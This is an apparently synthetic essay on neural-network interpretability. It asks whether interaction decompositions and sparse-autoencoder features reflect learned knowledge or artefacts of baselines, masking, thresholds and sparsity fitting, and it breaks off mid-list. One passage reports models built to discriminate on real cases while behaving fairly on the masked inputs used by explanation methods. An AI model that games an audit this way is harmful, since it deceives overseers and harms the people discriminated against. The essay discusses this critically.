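# Do the components of a neural network's explanation count as encoded knowledge or as mathematical artefacts?

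## The argument from a short, accurate explanation to encoded knowledge

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts the weights on examples until the function gives good answers. They can read every weight afterwards, but nobody designed the method the network uses to reach its answers. Interpretability researchers try to find out what such a network has learned. Many of their methods split something the network computes into a sum of simpler terms. When the sum is short and accurate, some researchers call its terms the knowledge the network uses, while others suspect that the terms are by-products of the splitting.

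Each term of such a sum is a component. A component is encoded knowledge if the network learned it from data and uses it to produce its outputs. It is an artefact if its existence or form comes from the method, the data or the analyst's choices rather than from what the network learned.

### Writing a network as a sum

A trained network takes an input with several parts, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, and in the simplest case returns one number, the score. In classification, the score is usually the log odds of the correct category, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the network gives that category to the probability it gives everything else. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 4.6 means about 99 to 1. The network computes intermediate lists of numbers, called activations, on the way from input to score.

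A decomposition rewrites the score, the activations or the weights as a sum, and any quantity can be written as a sum in many ways. Twelve is 7 + 5 and also 20 − 8, and nothing about twelve makes one better than the other. So any evidence a decomposition provides must come from properties that most other ways of writing the sum would lack.

One kind of decomposition divides the score among groups of input parts. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, use the example "he is a green hand". Neither "green" nor "hand" means "beginner", but the two together may push a network towards that meaning. To measure this effect, the analyst runs the network on masked states, which are copies of the sentence with some words replaced by a baseline value meant to represent absence. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the score for "beginner" is 0 with both words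 masked, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible and 2.0 with both. The single words account for 0.3, and the remaining 1.7 is the interaction of "green" and "hand", known in game theory as a Harsanyi dividend. Its order is 2 because it involves two parts. The five words have 32 subsets, including the empty one, and the interactions of all 32 always add up to the full score. An interaction is salient when its effect exceeds a threshold chosen by the analyst.

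The other kind works on activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained some on the language model Pythia-70M, whose main stream of activations has 512 dimensions. Training penalises both the gap between the original and rewritten activations and the total size of the coefficients, and the second penalty drives most coefficients to zero. The dictionary has more directions than the activations have dimensions because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more things than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is one direction in the dictionary together with the rule for when it is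 active. One feature that Cunningham and colleagues found is active on some apostrophes, while separate features cover "we'll" and "don't". When they removed it from the activations, the prediction of a following "s", as in "let's", fell most.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines "feature" more strictly, as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour associated with it. On that definition, a dictionary direction can be called a feature only after an experiment has shown that it has this causal effect. The looser sense has an advantage here because it leaves open whether features are real.

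### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The decomposition is faithful: its terms add up to what the network does.
2. The decomposition is parsimonious: a few terms do nearly all the work.
3. A short and accurate account is more likely than a long one to be the true account.
4. So the terms of the short, accurate account are, probably, what the network knows.

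Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state the argument most plainly in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*. They hold that a few salient interactions approximate the network's scores on every masked state of an input. They then appeal to Occam's razor, citing a 1987 result in learning theory, and argue that if so few terms explain the score, each term is more likely to reflect essential knowledge in the network than to be "a mathematical trick without clear meanings".

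This argument gets its force from the number of masked states that the same few terms must match. Matching a single score would be weak evidence, but an input with ten parts has 1,024 masked states, each of which switches some terms on and others off. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) kept only the hundred largest interactions for each input and still accounted for about 99.7% of the variance in the scores, across image classifiers, language models and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes. They infer from this combination of fidelity and conciseness that interactions are "primitive inference patterns" of the network. In their closing discussion, however, they grant that interactions are not the only possible representation, and describe the method as projecting whatever patterns the network has onto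 the space of interactions. This is a much weaker claim, since one can project almost anything onto almost any space.

Work on sparse autoencoders relies on the same reasoning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies a fundamental premise of the method, that optimising for accurate reconstruction and sparsity will produce directions that line up with the model's true features. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies the razor to the choice between autoencoders: "all else equal, prefer the more concise explanation".

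Each premise is less definite than it looks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two senses of "faithful" in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful when it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful when its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Interactions are only behaviourally faithful, because the analyst computes them from the network's output scores alone. A sparse autoencoder matches internal activations, but a match at one layer does not show how the network gets from that layer to the next. A report that an explanation is "99% faithful" is therefore ambiguous unless it states which kind of faithfulness was measured.

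"Parsimonious" can also mean either having few components or needing few bits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures the conciseness of a sparse autoencoder's account by the number of bits needed to describe the active features, and *Interpretability as Compression* points to cases where the two measures diverge. In a hypothetical example, one dictionary has 16,384 features, 50 of them active on a given word, and another has 1,048,576, with 40 active. Specifying which features are active takes about 486 bits for the first dictionary and 641 for the second. With eight bits for each coefficient, the totals are 886 and 961. The second account is longer despite having fewer components, even without counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself.

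The third premise needs to restrict the language used to measure an explanation's length. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) constructs a coordinate system in which a deep network has exactly one parameter. The rewritten network makes the same predictions, and its description could hardly be shorter, but the parameter corresponds to nothing measurable. Short formulas in physics matter because their symbols are tied to measurable quantities. Interactions are less vulnerable to this problem than the one-parameter network because their vocabulary (sets of words or patches) exists before the analysis starts, so the analyst cannot invent a new symbol that contains all the complexity, though it still matters who chose the words and patches.

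### The doubt, and Rudin's older objection

The clearest statement of the doubt comes from Li and Zhang, in the same laboratory and the same year as the argument itself. They point out that earlier work had only found a formula whose terms sum to the network's score, so the terms might be "just a mathematical transformation" with no meaningful concepts behind them. If a network really encodes concepts, they argue, a few should suffice for each input, the same ones should appear in other inputs of the same category, different networks trained on the same task should share them, and each should consistently push the classification in one direction. They found all this in most of the tasks they tried, but say they cannot prove it in theory. Zhou and colleagues cite the same findings in support of their definition, so the two groups disagree more about how much of this evidence Occam's razor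 can replace than about the evidence itself.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to the whole practice of explaining opaque models after the fact. Her main argument is that an explanation can agree with a model almost everywhere and use completely different features. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts*, describe her objection as a belief that many features of a trained black-box model cannot be expressed as symbolic concepts. That fairly conveys why their own proofs would matter, but Rudin's main argument is more damaging to premise-by-premise reasoning of this sort.

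Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. The model uses age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. An analyst who fits a simple explanatory model to its predictions could therefore derive the rule that the person will be arrested because they are black. This rule could match the predictions well but be false about the computation. Rudin thinks something like this went wrong when journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race.

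The rule about race is an artefact even though it is short, fairly accurate and easy to understand. Interactions avoid this problem because the analyst computes them by masking the network's own inputs, so if the network ignores an input, every interaction containing that input is zero. Still, agreement on outputs does not establish how a system computes them. This also applies to sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues warn that a stand-in model may contain features and circuits that do not exist in the original.

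Rudin also considers, but declines to make, the Occam-style argument that simple, accurate models exist because nature has simple truths. Rudin's alternative is that finite data usually permit many different models of about equal accuracy, and if there are enough of them, some will be simple. This argument is about models of data, and applying it to explanations of one network takes an extra step. If that step is sound, we should roughly expect to find a short, accurate explanation whether or not the network works the way the explanation describes.

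### Three complaints about "physical meaning"

Critics who say that components have no clear physical meaning may have any of three complaints in mind, and different evidence answers each.

One concern is that the components depend on the analyst's choices. For the baseline value, Li and Zhang used an average over samples for tables and photographs, zero for the pixels of handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for three-dimensional shapes. These choices are all sensible, but different ones would generally give different interactions. With sparse autoencoders, the size of the dictionary matters a great deal. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a single feature for punctuation marks may split into features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for the general category, which may be the one the network relies on. The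 pressure to use few features can also merge concepts. If red and triangular often occur together, the autoencoder can use one "red triangle" feature instead of two separate ones. Barez and colleagues report that even with every setting fixed, a new random starting point often leaves fewer than half of the features the same. They advise researchers to present features as one valid approximate decomposition, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns against reading a sparse autoencoder as revealing "the" unique set. Any measurement depends on some choices, but it is worrying if a component disappears under a change that ought to make no difference.

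Another objection is that the component has no causal role, or no location, in the network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the whole network encodes an interaction and that no particular neurons hold it. They consider this an advantage, since interactions carry over between networks and individual neurons do not, but it also means there is no obvious part to remove to test the effect. Features do have a location, a direction at a known layer, so researchers can run this test on them, as the apostrophe case showed. They have not done so for most features. They usually label a feature by looking at the text on which it is active, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) objects that such labels rest on correlation and leave the computational role of most features unexamined.

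The remaining complaint, that the component matches nothing a person recognises, is the weakest, though newcomers tend to find it the most natural. Zhou and colleagues concede the fact behind it, noting that a small ball and a large ball in a picture are equally easy for a person, but the large one is a far more complex concept for the network because it covers many more pixels. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. The definition of encoded knowledge does not require human recognition either. An unrecognisable component may be hard to use, but that does not make it an artefact. The rule about race shows that even a recognisable component can be an artefact.

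One complaint can also apply to a feature when others do not. A "red triangle" feature could be easy to name and change the output when somebody removes it, but its form could still result from the sparsity penalty.

### Which check tests which premise

Each of the first three checks below tests one premise. The others matter because the premises about fit and length could all be true and the conclusion still false. If a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, also had a short and accurate decomposition, faithfulness and parsimony would not be evidence of learning. A comparison system like this, which lacks the supposed knowledge, is called a null model.

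| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Compute the components and compare their sum with the network | Premise 1, and whether the fit could have failed at all |
| Count the components needed, and ask why they are few | Premise 2 |
| Work out what Occam's razor supports | Premise 3 |
| Apply the same method to a null model | The step to the conclusion: did the network learn the component? |
| Look for rival decompositions that fit equally well | Premise 3, and the complaint about the analyst's choices |
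| See whether components recur across inputs and networks | The step to the conclusion: is the component more than an accident of one input or one training run? |
| Change or remove a component and watch the output | The step to the conclusion: does the network use the component? |

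## Computing the components, and what an exact fit shows

The first premise of the argument is that the components add up to what the network does. This is easy to check when the components are interactions, because the analyst needs only the network's output scores.

### From a network to a table of scores

The analyst must first choose the input parts, the value that replaces a missing part, and the single number to explain. Zhang and colleagues illustrate current practice. For a sentence, they pick ten words or phrases by hand and mask one by replacing its internal vectors with a fixed vector meant to carry no information. The number they explain is the log odds of the next token (a word or piece of a word) that the language model predicts. For a photograph, they take the grid of activations a few layers into the image classifier, divide it into 25 blocks, and use the ten blocks with the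 largest average activation as the parts. The other fifteen blocks are never masked, so the resulting interactions describe how the network uses ten regions given the rest of the picture.

Stopping at ten parts keeps the computation manageable, because the network must run on all 2^n masked states of an input with n parts. With 25 parts, that is more than 33 million runs. To cover all 25 blocks, Zhang and colleagues merged neighbouring blocks into thirteen parts, which takes 8,192 runs.

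These runs produce a table with one score for each masked state. Write v(T) for the score when only the parts in T are visible. The interaction of a set S is then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of parts in S. A subset's score enters with a plus sign if the subset is smaller than S by an even number of parts (including zero), and with a minus sign otherwise. Here is the "green hand" example again, with new invented scores:

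| Visible words | Score v | Calculation | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "green" | 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| "hand" | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 4 | 4 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 | 2.5 |

For three parts, the formula starts from the score with all three visible, subtracts the scores for the three pairs, adds back the scores for the three single parts, and subtracts the score for the empty input.

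### Why the sum always matches

Adding up the interactions of every set whose parts are all visible recovers the score of a masked state. With both words visible, the sum is 0 + 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4, and with only "green" visible, it is 0 + 1 = 1. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that the sum matches the score exactly on all 2^n masked states, a property that later papers call universal matching.

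The proof of the exact fit uses no property of neural networks, so the fit isn't a discovery about them. Rearranged, the formula gives each interaction as the score of its set minus the interactions of all the smaller sets inside it. Adding those smaller sets' interactions back must therefore give the set's score.

The decomposition therefore fits any table of numbers exactly. Suppose we draw four numbers at random: 3 for the empty input, −7 for part A, 12 for part B and 1 for both. The interactions are 3, −10, 9 and −1. Adding them recovers −7 for A (3 − 10), 12 for B (3 + 9) and 1 for both (3 − 10 + 9 − 1). Because any numbers would fit exactly, an exact fit is no evidence about the network.

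Ren and colleagues conclude much more from their theorem, saying it "guarantees that the causal graph encodes the same logic" as the network. (The causal graph is their diagram of the interactions.) They also compare methods by average squared error over the masked states. For a five-layer network trained on census data, the error was 55.6 for Shapley values, which divide the score among individual parts, and below one hundred-billionth for interactions. Shapley values give only one number per part, so they cannot in general match the network's scores on all 2^n masked states. There are as many interactions as masked states, so they always fit exactly, and the tiny error comes from the computer's rounding.

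The same paper also contains a test that could have failed. The researchers took formulas with known structure, such as y = x1·x3 + x3·x4·x5 + x4·x6 with every input 0 or 1, and found that the strongest interactions were exactly the products in the formula. They then trained two networks to imitate functions of this kind, and the overlap was still 0.97 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. So the method finds this sort of structure when it exists and the baseline suits it. The test doesn't show whether a network trained on photographs has such structure.

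A fit can also fail once the analyst discards interactions. Zhang and colleagues now accept an inexact fit from the start so that they can use a shorter sum. They allow an error on each masked state of up to 2% of the average gap between the scores of full and fully masked inputs. A close match from a short sum is evidence of something, but only because the sum is short.

### What the axioms settle

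Papers on interactions usually support the formula with a list of axioms, meaning properties that a reasonable measure of joint effects ought to have. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, give seven:

- **Efficiency:** the interactions add up to the full score.
- **Linearity:** adding the scores of two networks adds their interactions.
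- **Dummy:** a part that always contributes the same amount, whatever else is visible, has no interactions with other parts.
- **Symmetry:** two parts that cooperate with the others in the same way have the same interactions with them.
- **Anonymity:** renumbering the parts changes nothing.
- **Recursion:** the interaction of "green" and "hand" is the effect of "green" with "hand" visible (4 − 0.5 = 3.5) minus its effect with "hand" masked (1), which is again 2.5.
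- **Interaction distribution:** if the score is some number c whenever all the parts in T are visible and zero otherwise, the formula returns c for T and zero for every other set.

Interaction distribution comes closer than anything else on the list to guaranteeing correctness. If the masked scores follow a single all-or-nothing rule, the formula returns that rule and nothing else.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, are sceptical of this kind of justification. Shapley values are unique only if one assumes additivity, the counterpart of linearity, and they quote game theorists who considered that axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The objection is weaker for interactions, because the requirement to match every masked state determines them all, and linearity then follows without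 a separate assumption.

However, that requirement itself assumes that an effect switches on only when all of its parts are visible. The axioms determine the size of the effects once this form of effect, the input parts, the baseline and the score are given, but they do not show that the network's computation has this form.

### OR interactions

The interactions so far are AND interactions, which take effect only when all their parts are present. Li and Zhang illustrate a different pattern with the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative. Suppose the sentiment score is 0 with both adjectives masked and −2 with at least one visible. The AND formula gives −2 for "boring", −2 for "disappointing" and +2 for the pair. The +2 only corrects for counting the same −2 twice, but a reader could easily take it to mean that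 the two words together express approval.

An OR interaction switches on when at least one of its parts is visible. Its formula is

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(N∖L), summed over every subset L of S,

where N is the set of all parts and N∖L is everything except L. The OR interaction of the empty set is just v(none). For the film review, both single-word effects come out as 0 and the pair gets −2, so a single term replaces three. "At least one visible" is the opposite of "all masked", which makes an OR interaction an AND interaction with the roles of visible and masked exchanged. Li and Zhang, in their study of symbolic concepts, accordingly treat OR as a special case of AND.

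OR interactions also match every table exactly, and again only one set of values does so for each table. For the "green hand" scores, the OR formula gives 3.5 for "green", 3 for "hand" and −2.5 for the pair. When only "green" is visible, the active terms are 3.5 and −2.5, which add to the correct score of 1. The same four scores therefore have two exact explanations, each unique in its own form, so an exact fit is not enough to choose between them. "Green" alone is worth 1 in one explanation and 3.5 in the other, and the joint effect changes sign.

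Recent work uses both forms by splitting every score into an AND share and an OR share. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) derives the combined version of universal matching, in which the score of a masked state equals the score of the empty input, plus every AND interaction whose parts are all visible, plus every OR interaction with at least one visible part. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) uses the same construction and assigns the empty input's score to the AND share.

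The combined form is more flexible, but its explanations are not unique. It has about twice as many effects as there are scores to match, and every way of splitting the scores fits exactly. Researchers choose the split that makes the total size of the effects smallest, but this rule can leave a tie. The AND explanation of "green hand" has effects of 1 for "green", 0.5 for "hand" and 2.5 for "green AND hand". Another explanation has 0.5 for "green", 3 for "green AND hand" and 0.5 for "green OR hand". Both match all four scores with three terms and a total size of 4, but "hand" has an effect of its own only in the first.

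### Can one number describe a joint effect?

Parts can duplicate each other, like the two adjectives, or achieve something only in combination. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) that a single signed score for a pair of parts mixes up this duplication (redundancy), the joint effect (synergy) and what each part contributes uniquely.

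The paper's theorem is narrower than the abstract suggests. It covers one function, which takes three random bits and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. No two of the bits carry any information about the output without the third. For this function, some pairwise methods return zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of plus or minus one quarter. Aghilar and colleagues write that the result is "not a universal impossibility statement".

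It also concerns scores for pairs, whereas the interaction formula assigns an effect to sets of every size. For the input (1, 1, 1), with each masked bit replaced by an average over 0 and 1, the score stays at 0.5 until all three bits are visible and then becomes 1. The formula gives a constant of 0.5, a three-way interaction of 0.5 and no other effects, which is a good description of the function.

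A version of the worry still holds, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) supports it better. A Taylor expansion writes a smooth function as a sum of products and powers of each input's distance from the baseline. Deng and colleagues prove that the interaction of a set is the total of all the expansion terms involving exactly the parts in that set. Different terms can therefore cancel. For f = x1·x2 − x1²·x2 with baseline (0, 0), the interaction is 1 − 1 = 0 at (1, 1) but 0.25 at (0.5, 1). An interaction near zero on one input is therefore weak evidence that the network does nothing with those parts jointly.

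### How the baseline changes the terms

The choice of baseline value is the more serious difficulty. Suppose two analysts explain f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), and one represents absence by 0 while the other uses −1.

| Quantity | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing visible | 0 | 1 |
| Score with only x1 visible | 0 | −1 |
| Score with only x2 visible | 0 | −1 |
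| Score with both visible | 1 | 1 |
| Constant term | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of x1 alone | 0 | −2 |
| Effect of x2 alone | 0 | −2 |
| Joint effect | 1 | 4 |

Both columns of effects add up to 1, and both match all four of their own scores. But one analyst reports only a joint effect, while the other reports that each input lowers the score and that the joint effect is four times as large. They differ because the joint effect is (x1 − b1)(x2 − b2), where b1 and b2 are the baseline values, so it depends on how far the input lies from the baseline as much as on the function.

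Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that wrong baseline values can greatly increase the number of interactions. If a function is a single product of terms like (x − δ), the baseline δ gives one interaction, but m wrong baseline values can give as many as 2^m. Their example is w(x1 − 2)(x2 − 3) at the input (3, 4). With the baseline (2, 3), the only effect is a joint effect of w. With (1, 1), there is a constant of 2w, single effects of −4w and −3w, and a joint effect of 6w. The Shapley values, which share each joint effect equally among its members, change from w/2 for each input to −w for the first and 0 for the second, so for positive w the first input appears to lower the output instead of raising it.

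A fixed baseline is also only one way to represent absence. *GRANITE* (2026) lists three: a baseline value, an average over values from the whole dataset (marginal masking), and an average over values that are plausible given the visible parts (conditional masking). It treats the choice among them as part of the definition of an explanation. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) derives a different decomposition of the same function from each. Readers therefore cannot fully interpret reported interactions unless the analyst says how absence was represented.

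### Inputs unlike anything in training

Networks are not normally trained on sentences with half their words blanked out or scans covered in black squares. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the third input is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third while keeping the others produces a combination that can hardly occur in the data. The network has learned little about such cases, yet its outputs for them are used to compute the explanation. Kumar and colleagues also describe work by other researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the altered inputs that an explanation method uses, so the explanations looked fair.

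The problem also arises without anyone cheating. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that an image classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant regions and leave the tumour visible, the prediction changes to "healthy". Masked scans drift systematically towards "healthy" across the dataset. An explanation based on interactions must then give some background patches positive effects on the tumour score, alone or jointly, because the score falls when they turn black. The effects would still sum exactly to the classifier's output, but they would describe how the classifier responds to black squares, which is not what a doctor wants to know.

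Conditional masking avoids strange inputs by filling the gaps with plausible values, but Kumar and colleagues call the choice of masking method a "catch-22". Under conditional masking, the analyst has to model how all the inputs depend on one another, and an input that the network ignores can receive credit because it helps to predict one that the network uses. Interactions can then have the same fault as the false rule about race in Rudin's example. They avoided it under the earlier method because masking an ignored input did not change the network's output.

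Conditional masking also makes the list of input parts matter in a new way, because adding a copy of a column changes the components. Suppose the score is 1 when A and B are both visible and 0 otherwise, so the only component is a joint effect of A and B. Then add a column C that is an exact copy of B. Seeing C now gives the same information as seeing B, so the formula gives 1 for A with B, 1 for A with C, and −1 for all three together. Kumar and colleagues show that Shapley values shift in the same situation. In this example, A's Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the predictions on real data are the same.

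Vision transformers allow a better kind of masking. They process an image as a set of separate patches, so the analyst can drop patches instead of painting over them, as *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) points out. In its examples, transformers still classify the reduced images correctly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network that needs a full grid of pixels, misclassifies the masked versions. The classifier in the tumour example was also a vision transformer, but it failed because the researchers had blacked out the patches rather than dropping them.

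Sridhar and colleagues propose a remedy that takes less computation than retraining. They leave the network unchanged and fit a simple linear correction to its output scores, so that predictions on masked inputs agree better with predictions on the originals. For two categories, the correction has only six adjustable numbers. It reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, and often did as well as retraining. This suggests that much of the distortion is a general drift towards certain answers. But interactions computed after the correction describe the network and the correction together, so someone who wants to know what the original network encodes should report the interactions both with and without it.

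### Choosing the baseline by a principle

Ren and colleagues, in the paper on absence states, judge a baseline by whether masking a part with it removes the patterns involving that part without creating new ones, not by how natural or strange it looks. Using twenty images each from datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs, they measured how much interaction strength remained or newly appeared after masking, relative to the original image and after subtracting the level found in pure noise. Zero baselines scored 1.17 on the digits and 0.66 on the photographs, and average values scored 0.30 and 0.80. These customary choices therefore do poorly even by the standards of researchers who rely on masking.

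They solve this by learning the baseline values. Since wrong values break one pattern into many, they look for the values that leave the fewest salient interactions, and they justify this with Occam's razor. The learned values scored 0.22 and 0.12 on the same measure, but that lead is not very informative because the search optimised something close to the measure. In a further test on 100 artificial functions whose correct baselines they could work out, the method recovered about 98% of the values.

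Whether this is circular depends on what the analyst wants to conclude. If there is independent reason to think that a network works through a few all-or-nothing patterns, it is sensible to choose the baseline that reveals them most clearly, much as one focuses a microscope by looking for the sharpest image. If the aim is to show that the network works that way, the shortness of the list is not independent evidence, because the analyst chose the baseline to produce a short list. Some of the evidence for the method is circular in the same way. In a test of Shapley values, learned baselines gave 100% accuracy against about 83% for zero baselines, but the researchers had derived the correct answers from the principle being tested, "the principle of the most simplified causality".

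Shortness cannot be the only criterion. If the baseline is the input itself, masking changes nothing, so every masked state has the same score and the whole explanation is one constant. That explanation is exact and as short as possible for every network. Another constraint has to rule it out, such as using one baseline for many inputs or keeping the baseline close to the average of the data.

Ren and colleagues, in the paper that proved universal matching, require each learned baseline value to stay within a tenth of a standard deviation of the average. The search can therefore adjust only n numbers, each by a small amount, while there are 2^n interactions. It could easily have failed to find a short list, so finding one is still some evidence. They also call learning the baseline the "safest" way to shorten an explanation, because the fit stays exact whatever values the search tries. For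 the same reason, the fit can't be used to detect a bad baseline. They acknowledge that defining the optimal baseline remains an open problem. Until it is solved, an analyst who tunes the baseline for sparsity should report the number of salient interactions before and after tuning, and should run the same search on a network that has learned nothing.

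## Checking that few components suffice, and why

Any table of scores has an exact decomposition, but very few tables have a short one. If a few dozen interactions reproduce all 1,024 masked scores of an input, that is a fact about the network, because a short sum might not have matched them. So the argument from Occam's razor depends mostly on its second premise, that a few components account for nearly all of the network's output.

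### How few the components are

Zhang and colleagues published the broadest counts in August 2026. They tested four image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet category. They also tested language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences, and PointNet, a classifier of three-dimensional shapes, on 100 motorbikes. Each photograph or sentence had ten input parts, which gives 2,048 candidates when AND and OR interactions count separately. Each motorbike had nine parts, such as the seat and the front wheel, which gives 1,024. The models averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient interactions per input, so on average at most 8% of the candidates were salient.

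The hundred largest interactions for each input account for 99.7% of the variance in the scores (an R² of 0.997). The remaining 0.3% corresponds to a typical error of about 5.5% of the scores' standard deviation.

That is a close match, but the sum has a hundred terms, more than the average number of salient interactions in any of the models. The researchers also added a constant to each sum to remove its average error. A hundred terms is about one for every ten scores for photographs and sentences, and about one for every five for motorbikes, which have only 512 masked states.

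R² can also be high simply because the joint effects hardly matter. If each part raises the score by roughly the same amount whichever other parts are visible, ten single-part effects account for nearly all the variance. To judge such a result, a reader therefore needs the R² of the single-part effects alone, since the improvement over it measures how much the joint effects contribute.

Earlier counts from the same laboratory are similar. In the paper that proved universal matching, Ren and colleagues needed 10 to 100 interactions for most networks. Li and Zhang (2023) found about 20 to 80 per input, and *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports the same pattern for other networks. In *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled into Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), Shen, Cheng and colleagues extended the test to the language model OPT-1.3B and approximated its scores with 50 to 200 interactions.

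### What the fitting procedure contributes

The interactions in the 2026 counts come from a search, not directly from the AND and OR formulas. The search looks for the split between AND and OR shares that minimizes the total size of the effects (the sum of their absolute values). In the early version that Li and Zhang describe, the analyst starts by halving each masked score, and a computer then moves an adjustable amount from one share to the other. As with sparse autoencoders, a penalty on total size drives many of the terms to zero.

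This can make an explanation much shorter. Suppose a network recognises the sky when at least one of ten patches is blue. The AND formula describes this with 1,023 interactions, all of size 1 and with alternating signs. A single OR interaction describes it equally well and reduces the total size from 1,023 to 1.

The procedure also has an error tolerance, ε, the largest gap it allows between the sum and the network's score on any masked state. Li and Zhang suggest 5% of the difference between the scores of the full and fully masked input. Zhang and colleagues use 2% of the average difference across inputs. Suppose the network's score is 1 with either of two parts alone and 2.05 with both. The exact explanation includes a joint effect of 0.05, and a tolerance of 0.05 removes it.

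The tolerance matters much more for large sets of parts. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) proves that independent random errors in the scores produce an error in each interaction whose variance doubles with every additional part. An interaction of ten parts combines 1,024 scores, so its error has a standard deviation 32 times that of a single score. If the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1% of the full range, the ten-part interaction has an error with a standard deviation of 32%. Without a tolerance, many high-order interactions could look salient for this reason alone. This is a good reason to have a tolerance, although it also gives the procedure another 1,024 numbers to adjust.

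Ren and colleagues had earlier adjusted the baseline values and discarded small effects, but they declined to optimise the effects directly because the results "usually lack sufficient support for their physical meanings". The later procedure only partly reverses that decision, since the formulas still tie the effects to the adjusted shares. But the same concern applies to the shares, because nothing in the network marks one part of a score as AND and the rest as OR.

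Even so, the procedure can't make every table sparse. If the scores were drawn at random, with a spread much larger than the tolerance, no choice of 80 terms would match all 1,024 masked states, because sums that short can match only a tiny fraction of such tables. Ren and colleagues also found that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, makes its interactions much sparser. This is evidence that the network itself affects how many interactions are needed.

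The best way to separate the two influences is to present the plain interactions beside the fitted ones. Chen and colleagues do this for language models and image classifiers, and report that most interactions have negligible effects. This would be a useful standard practice because readers could see how many terms the fitting removed.

### The threshold and the input parts

The number of salient interactions also depends on the threshold the analyst chooses. Li and Zhang called an interaction salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest effect for that input, and raised this to 10% for one of their later tests. Under this kind of rule, the count can fall merely because one effect grew. If the effects are 5, 1, 0.4 and 0.3, the 5% threshold is 0.25 and all four are salient. If the first effect were 10, the threshold would be 0.5 and only the first two would be salient.

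Zhang and colleagues set the threshold equal to the tolerance ε instead. This is reasonable, because an effect smaller than the permitted error isn't worth reporting. But they compute ε from an average over inputs. If the average gap between full and fully masked scores is 10, ε is 0.2, which is 2% of the average gap but 20% of the gap for an input whose own gap is 1. Inputs with small gaps will therefore tend to have few salient interactions, however the network processes them. Counts from 2023 and 2026 also aren't directly comparable, because the threshold rules differ.

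The choice of input parts can also shorten the list. Treating a hand-picked phrase such as "raining cats and dogs" as one part reduces the 15 possible interactions among its four words to a single effect. In photographs, only ten of the 25 blocks are ever masked, so even the "fully masked" picture is more than half intact. This probably keeps the classifier's scores from changing erratically.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test without any selection, treating every token in 15-token sentences as a part. The salient interactions still closely matched the scores of BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentiment, on all 32,768 masked states. Selection therefore cannot be the whole reason for sparsity, though the test covered only one small model and short sentences.

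### The 2024 theorem

The sparsity calls for an explanation, and the laboratory has proposed two. The first is by Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, the conference version of the paper that responded to Rudin. It assumes three things about a network and an input with n parts:

1. **No very large interactions.** Interactions above some order, which must be smaller than n, have no effect.
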